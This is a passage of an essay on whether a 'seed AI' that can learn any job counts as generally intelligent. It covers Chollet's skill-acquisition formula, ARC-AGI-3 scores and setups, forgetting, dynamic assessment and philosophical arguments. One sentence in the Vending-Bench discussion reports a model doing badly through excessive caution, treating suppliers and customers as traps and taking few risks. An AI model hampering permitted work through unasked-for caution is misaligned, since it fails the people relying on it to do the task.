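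LeCun also estimated how few of the possible visual tasks a brain could do. If each fibre is either on or off, a million fibres can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns. A function that recognises something, such as a face, assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. If a brain can store 10¹⁸ bits, which is a generous assumption, it can represent at most 2^(10¹⁸) of these functions. That is a tiny fraction of the total, because 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030, which is far larger than 10¹⁸.

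The calculation is correct, but it also applies to machines. A computer with a billion times as much memory would still represent almost none of these functions. Nearly all of them follow no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answers to all 10^301,030 inputs, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could set such a task or check the result. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but almost all the others could never arise in practice.

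The imaginary surgery is a better argument, because people can describe the task of seeing through scrambled fibres and a machine could learn it. Nearby points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so a program could compare the signals, work out which fibres belong next to each other and restore the picture. But nobody has performed the operation, and LeCun infers his prediction from how the cortex is wired.

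### Yampolskiy's argument that humans are not general

Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some other agent can learn and no human can would show that humans are not general. He offers several candidates that specialised AI systems could already do, including estimating what a person's face looks like from their voice, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. He also quotes Chollet's examples of human limits. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but much worse at finding the longest, and they can't cope with spaces of four or more dimensions.

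The argument works if humans cannot learn these tasks, which is hard to establish because few people have spent ten years trying to identify smokers from their retinas. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information, then showing that even 120 years would not be enough to learn the task. He does not do this calculation for any task, and the result would depend on how the person is assumed to learn. For example, a person would need decades to study as many chess positions as AlphaZero did, but people learn to play well, though not as well as AlphaZero, from far fewer.

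His argument also concerns people without computers. The limits largely disappear if people can use any tool they can build, because they could then build a superintelligent AI. Genewein and colleagues observe that humans could in theory do whatever such an AI can by building one first. A claim about what people can learn therefore has to specify which tools they may use, just as a claim about a seed AI has to specify how much help it gets from engineers.

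Yampolskiy thinks a machine could do better than humans by combining many specialised programs and choosing the right one for each problem. He also says the no-free-lunch theorem would not apply to such a machine. He is wrong about the theorem, because a program that chooses among other programs is itself a program, and it too would average 1.5 out of 3 on the lamp. It could still outperform every human on the problems that people care about, which would be enough for most purposes.

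### In principle, in a feasible time, and all at once

"It can learn all tasks" could mean that a system can learn each task in principle, that it can learn each one in a feasible time, or that it can know how to do all of them at once.

Taken literally, the claim is false even in principle. No person or machine can learn to tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and no agent that gets only one try can learn the task of the two doors. But theory supports Hassabis if a task is computable, allows unlimited attempts and comes with a test that shows when the learner has succeeded. A computer with unlimited time and memory, or a person with unlimited time and paper, could work through all possible programs, running each for longer and longer, until one passed the test.

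The ability to learn any task in principle is therefore a poor definition of general intelligence, because a short and very stupid program would qualify. As Legg and Hutter point out, a system that solves a problem by trying a vast number of solutions may not need much intelligence. Such a program would also be hopelessly slow, like the Gödel machine's search through all possible proof-writing programs.

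The best evidence about what people can learn in a feasible time comes from the jobs they already do. Somebody has learned each of these jobs, usually within a few years, although not everyone could learn every job to a professional standard. This evidence does not cover all the tasks that machines can learn, and Yampolskiy's examples suggest that people working unaided will never be able to learn all of those tasks in a feasible time.

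Machines have learned many tasks that people can do and some that people cannot, but often with a separately designed or trained system for each. Nobody has yet shown one system learning every job on Nilsson's list. Genewein and colleagues also describe limits that would apply to any machine. Some problems may need more computation than any physical computer could provide. Some lessons take a fixed amount of time. For example, a system that learns from how patients recover has to wait for them to recover unless it can simulate them accurately.

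No person can know how to do everything at once. If the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list took an average of one year each to learn, one person would need 1,500 years to learn them all, and would forget many of the early ones before finishing. Societies manage by dividing the work. Machines have an advantage, since a large language model already covers more subjects than any person. But its memory is also finite, and training it on something new can damage what it learned before.

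Developers can avoid that damage by training a separate copy for each job, as DeepMind did for AlphaZero's three games. The result would look like the patchwork of specialised programs that can pass Nilsson's employment test, except that every copy would come from the same seed. A seed also might not need to keep all its skills. If it could learn any of the 1,500 jobs in an hour, an employer would hardly care whether it already knew them.

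## How the capacity to learn can be measured

Before relying on such a system, the employer would want evidence that it could learn the jobs. Testing its present skill would not be enough, because skill also depends on how much the system has practised and what its designers built in.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well, we can assume that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't assume this of Deep Blue, because its programmers built in much of its chess knowledge. A low score is just as hard to interpret, since it may only mean that the system has not yet been trained on the task.

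### Chollet's formula

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and priors (the knowledge and assumptions it starts with). If two systems start with similar priors and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

In slightly simplified notation, his formula for the intelligence of a system is

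I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the pass mark, the level of skill at which a system counts as having solved the task.
- ω is the value we place on reaching the pass mark. A task that matters to nobody can have a value of zero.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the pass mark.
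- P stands for priors. It is the fraction of the shortest successful program for the task that the system already contains at the start.
- E stands for experience. It is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same program's length.
- GD is generalization difficulty. It is the fraction of the successful program that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

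Generalization difficulty, the least familiar of these, is high when the simplest solution that does well in training does poorly on the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one would succeed.

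To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose two learners are both certain to reach the pass mark on the same task, and ω and θ are both 1. Generalization difficulty depends on what each learner starts with, so it can differ between them, but here it is 0.5 for both.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P + E | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
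| Score, GD / (P + E) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A skill test would rank A and B equal, but A scores twice as high on this measure because it needed half as much information. If only half of the possible courses of training led A to pass, its score would drop to 0.5, the same as B's. A third system, whose designers had written the whole solution into it, would have nothing left to learn, so its generalization difficulty and its score would both be zero.

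The formula measures learning efficiency, not learning potential. Chollet has separate terms for the range of tasks a system can learn (its scope) and the best skill it can reach on each of them (its potential), and he considers neither a measure of intelligence by itself. A seed AI that could learn every human job, but needed a thousand years of practice for each, would have enormous scope but very little intelligence in his sense. Chollet compares systems only over a range of tasks that all of them can learn. This keeps the formula from favouring a fast learner with a narrow range, which Goldfeder and colleagues' measure of speed does favour. An employer choosing a seed AI would need to know its scope as well as its efficiency.

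### Why nobody can calculate the score

Three of the formula's terms depend on the length of the shortest program that does something. No general method can compute that length, just as none can compute AIXI. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) adds that no program can even estimate the length to within a fixed margin of error.

Gurevich also objects that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter defended their own measure on the grounds that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length. But generalization difficulty is one length divided by another, and adding the same number to both can change the ratio greatly. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01, which makes the task trivial. In a language that makes both lengths a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001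 / 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, the maximum. Such a language would be very contrived, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on a sensible one, but they still could not compute the lengths.

Gurevich does not think this matters much to Chollet's approach, because the mathematics serves mainly as inspiration. That seems right, since Chollet wrote that it would generally be impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, setting the same pass mark for all of them, and counting how much experience each one needs to reach it. A test can set a pass mark and count experience quite well, but it is much harder to match priors when comparing a person with a model trained on most of the internet.

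### ARC-AGI-3, a test with no instructions

Chollet's first test of this kind, now known as ARC-AGI-1, was a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge needed is what Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complicated rules.

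Because every puzzle was new, developers could not train a model on the answers, but they could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that leading models had received something like this training, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, reports as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC puzzles use the same numbers for those colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

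ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. An AI system learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. The first level of each game is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

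The score depends on how many actions the player takes. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. For each level, the score is

(actions taken by a typical person / actions taken by the AI)²

The typical person is roughly the median of those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 percent. If it needs 100, it gets 1 percent. Because the ratio is squared, a system that tries everything until something works gets almost nothing, even if it eventually wins. A system can score slightly above 100 percent on a level, so an efficient level can make up for an inefficient one. Later levels count for more, and a system cannot get full marks for a game without finishing it.

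Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games does not mean that most people could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

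### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The foundation tested four leading models in March 2026, and the best scored 0.5 percent. Within eight months, one model had a perfect score. The table gives results on the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, and on an adapted setup, which uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory during a game.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
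|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The July figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score. The same model's standard score is from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and both scores for Fable 5.2 are from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

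In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In another setup, where it could write programs, it built a maze solver for one game and then extended it as guards and patrols appeared.

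This is strong evidence that a frozen model can learn within a session. The private games have rules the model has not seen, and its parameters do not change while it plays, so it must work out each game's rules from what happens on the screen. It can do this with less experience than most people need, but at a higher cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 a game plus a small bonus for each one they solved.

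The scores are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the test counts only the experience a player gets during the game. It leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which belongs in P. People bring years of experience too, and many have played video games, but a developer can give a model far more practice at the kind of task being tested.

This may have helped Claude Opus 5, the first model in the table to pass 10 percent. ARC Prize credited its score to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder also reports that it improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common rules before its first move, but scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though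 his test cannot establish what the training data contained or how much of the later models' success has the same cause.

Action counts do not show how a player learned a game. A person might take the same number of moves to find the goal by careful experiment as by a lucky guess. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, which researchers can compare with the models' records.

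ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an AGI. It points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. They are also short, and a frozen model keeps nothing from one game to the next.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Chollet's formula also leaves out this problem. For simplicity, he assumed that a system returns to its original state before each new task, though he noted that the definitions could be extended to a lifetime of learning. A school-leaver who forgot wiring whenever she started on plumbing could therefore still score very well on his measure.

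A neural network that keeps training during use is liable to lose abilities it learned earlier. For example, a tiny model that predicts the bill in a café might have two parameters, its estimates of the price of a coffee and the price of a cake, which both start at zero. The first bill is £6 for one of each. Training raises both estimates equally, to £3 each, which makes the prediction right. The next hundred customers order only coffee, at £2. Training lowers the coffee estimate to £2 and leaves the cake estimate at £3. The model now predicts £5 for the first order, which it used to get right.

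Prices of £2 and £4 would fit every bill, but the model does not find them because it is no longer trained on the first bill. A large network has billions of parameters instead of two, but it uses many of them for more than one task, so learning a new task can overwrite an old one in the same way. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In an early demonstration, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It began to get the first set of sums wrong after a single round of practice on the second.

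The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If the café model saw both kinds of bill in turn, it would settle on the right prices. But the system then has to store its old examples and keep training on them, and the collection grows as long as the system keeps learning. Another remedy is to work out which parameters matter most to the old tasks and let those change only slowly. This protects what the system has learned but makes it less able to learn new tasks.

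A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. This is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. With one choice of settings, accuracy on a new task fell from 89 percent near the start to 77 percent by the two-thousandth task, about the same as a much simpler model without hidden layers. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer use them. The networks kept learning well if the researchers continually reset a few of the least useful units to random values. These networks were far smaller than a modern language model, so the numbers may not apply to one.

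A test of lasting learning has to detect both problems. Suppose a seed AI learns three trades, one after another, and an examiner tests it on all three after each course.

| After the course in | Wiring | Plumbing | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 80 | – | – |
| Plumbing | 60 | 80 | – |
| Bookkeeping | 50 | 70 | 65 |

Reading down the columns shows that the seed has forgotten 30 points in wiring and 10 in plumbing, an average of 20. To detect loss of plasticity, the examiner also needs a fresh copy of the seed that takes only the bookkeeping course. If the copy scores 80, the two earlier courses have reduced the seed's ability to learn a third by 15 points. If the copy also scores 65, bookkeeping is just harder. Testing the seed on each course only when that course ends would give scores of 80, 80 and 65, which would not show the forgetting or explain the lower third score.

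### Prompts, notes and fine-tuning as substitutes

Developers mostly avoid both problems by freezing their models, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. The software around the model then has to store information as saved conversations, summaries or notes.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the testing method matters even within a single game. The official ARC-AGI-3 software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

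ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on private games. In the standard setup, the model had to write down anything it would need later, while in the adapted setup its reasoning carried over from move to move. The table shows Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Written notes only | Reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
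| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was carried over. When it had only its notes, it generally did better at higher levels of effort, perhaps because it had to work out again whatever it had left out of its notes, though the drop from "none" to "low" doesn't fit this explanation. Notes can therefore support a lot of learning, but they contain only what the model wrote down. Similarly, an electrician who lost her memory every night could record in a diary which cable goes where, but would find it much harder to record how to tell that a connection feels loose.

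People disagree about which column shows the model's real ability. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize considered a single setup the fairest way to compare developers. OpenAI replied that a score always reflects the setup as well as the model. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Measurements of learning potential should state the setup along with the score, because the definition includes outside help.

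Neither setup gives the model a lasting memory, because the reasoning carries over only until the game ends. Longer tasks are harder. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated business for a year. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, had disappointing results on Vending-Bench and struggled with memory. Excessive caution also contributed, since the model treated its suppliers and customers as possible traps and took few financial risks.

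Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so what it teaches can last. It works well for a narrow skill with clear examples. In 2024, a version of fine-tuning that trains the model further during the test reached 53.5 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while models that relied only on their original training still did badly.

Fine-tuning is less reliable as a way to teach facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a certain man had composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked about the man, but did no better than chance when asked who had composed the piece. If the same fact was in the prompt, they could use it in either direction. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a fact can be much less useful to a model in its parameters than in the prompt. Continual learning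 would need to move lessons from the prompt into the parameters without losing their meaning or overwriting anything else.

### Tests of learning in people

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with children. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who both do as well on an ordinary test as a typical eight-year-old. An examiner then helps them with harder problems, by asking leading questions or showing how to begin. With this help, one child can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky argued that the children were at different stages of development, although they did equally well on the first test.

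Tests based on this idea are called dynamic assessment. In one form, the examiner tests a child, teaches a short lesson and tests the child again. In another, the examiner gives a fixed series of hints, from vague to explicit, and counts how many the child needs. Both measure something closer to learning potential than an ordinary exam does, and some psychologists call it that.

Improvement is hard to measure by comparing scores before and after a lesson. A child who scores 90 out of 100 before the lesson can gain only 10 points, while one who scores 30 can gain 70, so the better learner does not always gain more. Subtracting one score from the other also combines their errors. If chance typically shifts each score by 5 points, it shifts the difference by about 7 (5 × √2), which could easily hide a real gain of 6 points. Counting the hints a learner needs avoids the subtraction, but the result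 then depends on how good the hints are.

Dynamic assessment predicts later attainment, though its advantage over ordinary tests varies. Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that it predicted better for pupils with disabilities than for other pupils, and better when every child received the same help than when the examiner adapted the help to each child's answers. It was also better at predicting scores on tests of specific skills than at predicting teachers' opinions. It seems most useful for children whose ordinary scores are a poor guide to what they could learn. A seed AI's ordinary scores would be a poor guide too, which is why such a test would be useful for it.

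Another study from 2008, by Lynn Fuchs, Donald Compton and colleagues, shows what kind of learning such a test predicts. In the autumn, the researchers taught some simple algebra to 122 pupils aged about eight or nine and recorded how well they responded. The pupils then had 16 weeks of lessons on word problems, either the usual lessons or an improved version. The type of teaching was enough to explain the results on problems much like those in the lessons. To explain the results on less similar problems, the researchers also needed to know the pupils' language skills, their earlier mathematics and how they had responded to the algebra. The short test of learning therefore helped predict how well pupils could apply the lessons to less similar problems, beyond what their existing skills predicted.

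Examiners could adapt the method for a seed AI by testing the system on an unfamiliar job, giving it a fixed course of teaching, and testing it again in a new session some weeks later, much as Reynolds suggests for his durable-learning index. The result might predict less than it does for children. Children have similar brains, so a child who learns algebra quickly probably learns other school subjects fairly quickly too. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours but could not have learned algebra. Researchers would have to check separately whether the test predicts later learning in machines, and perhaps check again for each new design.

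### Tasks outside the test

Tests can only set a minimum for a system's learning potential. Passing shows that the system can learn a task under the conditions of the test, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better teacher or setup might have succeeded. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol looked nearly three times as capable once OpenAI stopped its reasoning from disappearing. Chollet defines a system's potential on a task as the best result it could reach after the best possible course of training, and nobody can try every course.

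Tests also cover only some of the tasks. Suppose an examiner picks 60 of the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list at random, and a seed learns all 60. If the seed could not learn 5 percent of the jobs on the list, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5 percent. The examiner can be fairly confident that the seed could learn at least 95 percent of the jobs, but it might still be unable to learn 70 or so, and the test would not identify them.

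A test score supports a statistical inference about untested tasks only if the tested tasks were chosen at random from a complete list. The games in ARC-AGI-3 share a common format, with a small grid, a few keys and a definite way to win. A perfect score is good evidence that a system could learn other games of that kind, but it is not statistical evidence that the system could learn to wire a house, because house wiring was never among the tasks that could have been chosen. That inference requires a further reason to think that the two kinds of learning depend on the same abilities.

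## Whether the potential to learn counts as general intelligence

Even if nobody doubted that a new seed AI could learn to wire houses, keep accounts and do most other jobs, people could still disagree about whether it already had general intelligence or would only acquire it along with those skills.

### Aristotle's three stages

Aristotle, in *De Anima* (On the Soul, about 350 BC), distinguished three senses in which we call a person "a knower". In the first, she can learn grammar because she is human, so everyone is a knower in this sense from birth. In the second, she has already learned it. In the third, she is using it at this moment, for example to recognise a letter A. The classicist Myles Burnyeat writes in *De Anima II 5* (2002) that by grammar Aristotle meant only reading and writing.

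A learner needs instruction and must change many times to move from the first stage to the second, but then only has to decide to move to the third, provided nothing gets in the way. Aristotle noted that the first two stages had no separate names, so people describe both in the same words. For example, we might say that a boy could become a general and say the same of a grown man, but mean quite different things.

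A system can be able to learn a skill, already have it, or be using it. Intelligence doesn't require using the skill, since a surgeon is still intelligent when she is asleep. The dispute about seed AI is over whether being able to learn skills is enough for general intelligence.

An animal or a program can be at different stages for different abilities. Aristotle thought that animals are born at the second stage for their senses, so they do not have to learn to see as a child learns to read. S1, the program that learned to hold a conversation, began at the first stage for conversation but at the second stage for picking out hands and words, because its equipment did that for it.

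### The case for counting potential

One argument for counting the potential to learn as general intelligence is based on newborns. People commonly think of human beings as generally intelligent, including babies, even though a newborn would fail every test of reading, reasoning or paid work. If a newborn has general intelligence, it must be because of what the child could learn.

Someone who defines intelligence by competence can reply that a newborn belongs to an intelligent species and will probably become intelligent, but isn't yet. Aristotle's first sense of "knower" also describes the kind of creature a person is. We are confident that this kind of creature can learn because billions of earlier babies did. A new seed AI design has no such record. The argument therefore shows that people sometimes give credit for potential when they are very sure of it, not that potential is intelligence.

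A second argument starts from the fact that no adult can do most jobs, so every individual fails Nilsson's employment test. One response is to define general intelligence by what people could learn. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, instead says that a human being is not an AGI. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that people start with some basic skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning to gain it.

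Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text, strengthened this picture because it improves a model at more or less everything at once. He thinks the ideas of AGI and pre-training together "overshot the target".

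Sutskever would aim instead for something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a great student who doesn't know very much but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel suggested that this meant aiming for a mind that can learn every job rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever agreed. His fifteen-year-old would start out more capable than many seed AIs, since she can presumably read and follow instructions.

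The fact about adults doesn't force anyone to count potential as general intelligence, however. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by testing basic abilities, such as reading and reasoning, that an educated adult already has. A supporter of OpenAI's definition can agree with Sutskever that no human is an AGI, because the definition is meant to describe a system that would transform the economy, not one person. Todd makes the related point that employers hire specialists rather than people picked at random. An AI that matched one ordinary adult would therefore still be a long way from replacing a workforce.

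Sutskever's comparison of two students gives a better reason to care about potential. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. As in Chollet's argument about practice, the second student's results are harder to explain than the first's without some general ability to learn.

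Sutskever said that AI models were like the first student, but even more extreme. This may be less true now that some models can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

### Wang's definition

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2022) builds on the same intuition and defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has to work with incomplete knowledge and limited computing time, and it improves with experience. A calculator that always gives the same answer to the same sum isn't intelligent by this definition, however hard the sum.

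Wang separates a system's skill at time t, S(t), from the rate at which the skill grows, S′(t), and distinguishes four patterns:

| Type of system | Skill, S(t) | Rate of growth, S′(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation | Constant | Zero |
| Ordinary machine learning | Rises, then levels off | Falls to about zero |
| Adaptation | Keeps rising | Roughly constant |
| Superintelligence | Keeps rising | Rises too |

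He would call S(t) skill or expertise and S′(t) intelligence. Like Chollet, he thinks skill is a fair guide to learning ability in people, who start out fairly alike, but not in machines. Suppose two systems both score 80 after four years, but one started at 80 and the other at 20. The first has learned nothing, while the second has gained 15 points a year. The frozen expert is like the first, with a very high S(t) and an S′(t) of zero.

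Wang supports his definition with the history of IQ, which was originally a child's mental age divided by her actual age, times 100. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Wang reads this ratio as a rate of learning, but it is the average rate since birth, which may differ from the current rate. Modern IQ tests instead compare people with others their own age.

A more serious difficulty is that a seed AI's rate of growth may change. Wang treats the rate as roughly constant because it comes mainly from the system's design, but a learner that knows very little may learn slowly at first, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued. Suppose a seed and a more limited system both start at 0. The seed's scores at the end of its first four years are 1, 4, 20 and 70, while the limited system reaches 10 in its first year and stays there. If we judge them by their growth in the first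 year, the limited system is ten times as intelligent. A better measure would be the total gain over a stated period long enough for the slow start not to matter.

Wang also sets aside the last row of the table as a theoretical possibility. His definition therefore suits a seed AI that keeps learning with a fixed method, like Turing's child machine, better than one that improves its own ability to improve.

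### Whether potential is too cheap

The most common objection to counting potential as general intelligence is that almost anything has it. A new computer with an empty disk could run any program, including one that does every job on Nilsson's list. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, José Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks whether a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, could acquire any ability with the right education if we ignore speed. He asks the same about people, since they can also follow any program with pencil and paper. If both could, potential would not distinguish a person from a laptop.

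Aristotle considers a similar problem in his *Metaphysics*, where he asks whether earth is potentially a man, since a man's body comes from such materials. He answers that earth is potentially a man only once it has become seed, "and perhaps not even then", so being a possible ingredient of something is not enough to be potentially that thing. Similarly, he says that only the kind of thing that medicine or luck can heal is potentially healthy.

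An empty computer, like the earth, would learn nothing from four years in a classroom with excellent teachers. It can do Nilsson's jobs only if somebody else writes the programs, which is the hard part. Wang's definition also rules out a program that tries every possible program in turn, because that search depends on unlimited resources.

So the complaint succeeds against potential without limits, but not against potential within limits. The trouble comes from Hernández-Orallo's condition "if we ignore speed". He opens the chapter with the psychologist Charles Spearman's suggestion to think of general intelligence as power, meaning energy divided by time, instead of energy. A very slow learner and a fast one might eventually reach the same level, but we have good reason to treat them differently.

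An untrained neural network is a harder case than the empty computer, because training really does change it.

### Whether anyone can verify it in advance

Another objection is that nobody can observe potential until it has become competence. If a company claims its seed AI could learn every job, customers cannot check that on the first day, whereas they can check a claim of competence by giving the system a task.

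Being able to do a task and being able to learn it are less different than they look. As Hernández-Orallo writes, "Every ability is a potential." A pilot sitting in a café can land an aircraft, but we can only infer this from her training and past landings. Her next landing might be in weather that no test covered, so even calling her competent involves a prediction. Predicting that a beginner will learn to fly is riskier because more has to go right.

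Software potential can also be tested by copying, which is impossible with children. A laboratory can make ten identical copies of a seed, train nine as electricians and leave the tenth untrained. If all nine succeed, the tenth almost certainly has the same potential. If six succeed, its chance is probably around two in three. The method works only for tasks that the other copies have tried, and it requires fully training them. By then the laboratory also has several trained electricians, so its customers may care much less about the tenth copy's potential.

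Difficulty in verifying something is a reason to be cautious about claiming it, but does not show that it is absent. For example, a medical condition that doctors can diagnose only after ten years still exists in the first year.

### Effects on the world

People who prefer capability-based definitions often care mainly about what AI will do to the world. Todd thinks it is worth drawing the line at human level for this reason. An AI with a narrower range of abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive, but one that can do almost everything people can might act as an independent agent, more like an addition to the workforce or even a new species. He thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth, or to people losing control of their future. He also rejects the reply that current AI would be an AGI if someone built the right software around it, because he argues that we don't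 have AGI until someone has built that software.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a new seed AI, which cannot yet cure patients or replace workers. Most of an AI system's effects come from what it can do, and its potential to learn matters because it leads to that ability.

The longer a seed AI takes to learn, the more it matters whether we count its potential or its competence. Suppose an employer wants an electrician for ten years. A seed that learns the trade in an hour can work for practically the whole time, so it hardly matters whether we count its potential or wait an hour and count its competence. One that needs four years to learn can work for six. One that needs twenty is useless to her, so the choice matters a great deal.

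Copying shortens the delay further. Training 1,000 people for four years each takes 4,000 years of study, but a company could train one copy of a seed for four years and then duplicate it 1,000 times. Patel imagined copies learning different jobs across the economy and then combining what they had learned into one model that could do every job, even if it never redesigned itself. This would require a way to merge the lessons without losing any, which is an unsolved part of continual learning.

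A system that can do today's jobs but cannot learn may also become less useful as those jobs change. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, ask whether people should design machines to be intelligent or potentially intelligent. An already intelligent machine is probably the better purchase for a factory that will make the same part for thirty years. A hospital that adopts new treatments every year may do better with a potentially intelligent one, as long as someone else can care for the patients while it learns.

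### Learning as a present ability

A school-leaver who cannot wire a house can already listen to an instructor, copy a demonstration and notice her own mistakes. She is at Aristotle's first stage for wiring, which she could learn to do, but at the second for learning from a teacher, which she already knows how to do. She reaches the third when she uses that ability in a class. Someone who defines general intelligence by present competence can therefore accept much of the case for potential by counting learning as a present ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

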